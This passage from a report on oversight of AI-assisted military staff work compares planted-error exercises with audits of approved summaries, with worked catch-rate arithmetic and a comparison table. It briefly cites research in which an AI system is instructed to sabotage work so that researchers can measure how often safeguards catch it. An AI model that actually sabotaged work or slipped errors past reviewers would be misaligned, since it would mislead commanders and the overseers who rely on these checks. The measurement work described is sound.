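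Even with test results, somebody must judge what catch rate is good enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant and organisations could justify whatever they had done after the fact. An army could avoid this by setting the pass mark before the exercise. For example, it could require staff to remove at least 80% of the errors that would change a decision.

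Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear answer. For a staff, the reverse order also makes sense. An exercise would establish the catch rate, and a short monthly checklist would show whether the conditions behind it still hold. The questions would be factual, such as whether the model version has changed or whether officers can still open the engineers' files. The checklist would also help a staff decide how often to repeat a test as systems and personnel change, which the paper leaves open.

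### Auditing real work afterwards

Another approach is to look for errors in work that reviewers have already approved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to do AI research. A company would randomly sample AI-generated code, data analyses and other outputs. For each, it would record the kind of human review, how far AI helped with that review, any defects found, their severity and when they were found. It would then report the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery.

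Chan and colleagues contrast the audit with controlled experiments in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage the work and count how often the company's safeguards catch it. Such experiments measure what oversight can catch, while the audit measures what it achieved in practice. They rate the audit as the most laborious of the ways they suggest for companies to track oversight, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in something as complicated as a scientific paper.

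A headquarters could draw 2,000 statements at random from the AI-assisted summaries it issued last month and have auditors check them. If 24 are false, about 1.2% of the statements that reached the commander were wrong, or 6 a day at 500 statements a day. This estimate doesn't depend on how planted errors compare with natural ones. But it can't separate the model's accuracy from the staff's checking. If the model gets 4% of statements wrong and the staff misses 30% of those errors, 1.2% of the issued statements will be false, the same as if the model gets 1.5% wrong and the staff misses 80%. To tell these cases apart, auditors also need the model's unedited drafts. At ten minutes a statement, checking the 2,000 would take one auditor about 333 hours.

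| Question | Planted-error exercise | Audit of past work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What share of errors does the staff catch? | Controllers have a full list of the planted ones | Auditors can estimate it from saved drafts, but may miss errors themselves |
| Do unforeseen kinds of error get through? | No evidence, unless natural errors remain in the draft | Auditors can find them |
| How would the staff handle a rare, dangerous error? | Controllers can plant one | Only if one happened and is in the sample |
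| Where did an error go, and how fast did someone challenge it? | Controllers can log every step | Only if the headquarters kept detailed records |
| Was the staff working normally? | Perhaps not, if it suspected a test | Yes, unless it expected an audit |
| Which errors could no source expose at the time? | Controllers exclude them | Later events may reveal some |

Auditors who work a month later may know that the bridge collapsed or that the rocket battalion never existed, an advantage (last row) that no exercise can match. They should record separately whether the staff could have known this at the time, because an error that only later events exposed belongs in the risk estimate but isn't evidence of careless checking.

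Auditors can overlook errors just as staffs can, and Chan and colleagues warn that processes designed to catch human errors may work less well on AI errors. Controllers can use error seeding to estimate how many errors the auditors miss, by planting some in the auditors' copies, which nobody will use for operations. If the auditors catch 18 of 20 planted errors along with the 24 natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is 24 × 20/18, or about 27, so they probably missed about three. This again assumes that both kinds are equally easy to catch, but the correction is small when the auditors catch nearly everything.

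An army that ran both an exercise and an audit on the same headquarters could measure how well the exercise score transfers to real work. If the model is wrong 4% of the time, 80 of the 2,000 statements the headquarters issues would start out false. If the staff caught 70% of those, as they did in the exercise, 24 would remain. If the audit estimates that 48 remain, the staff caught only 40% of the errors in their ordinary work. Auditors could then examine the extra errors one by one to see whether officers lacked a source, lacked time or never checked.
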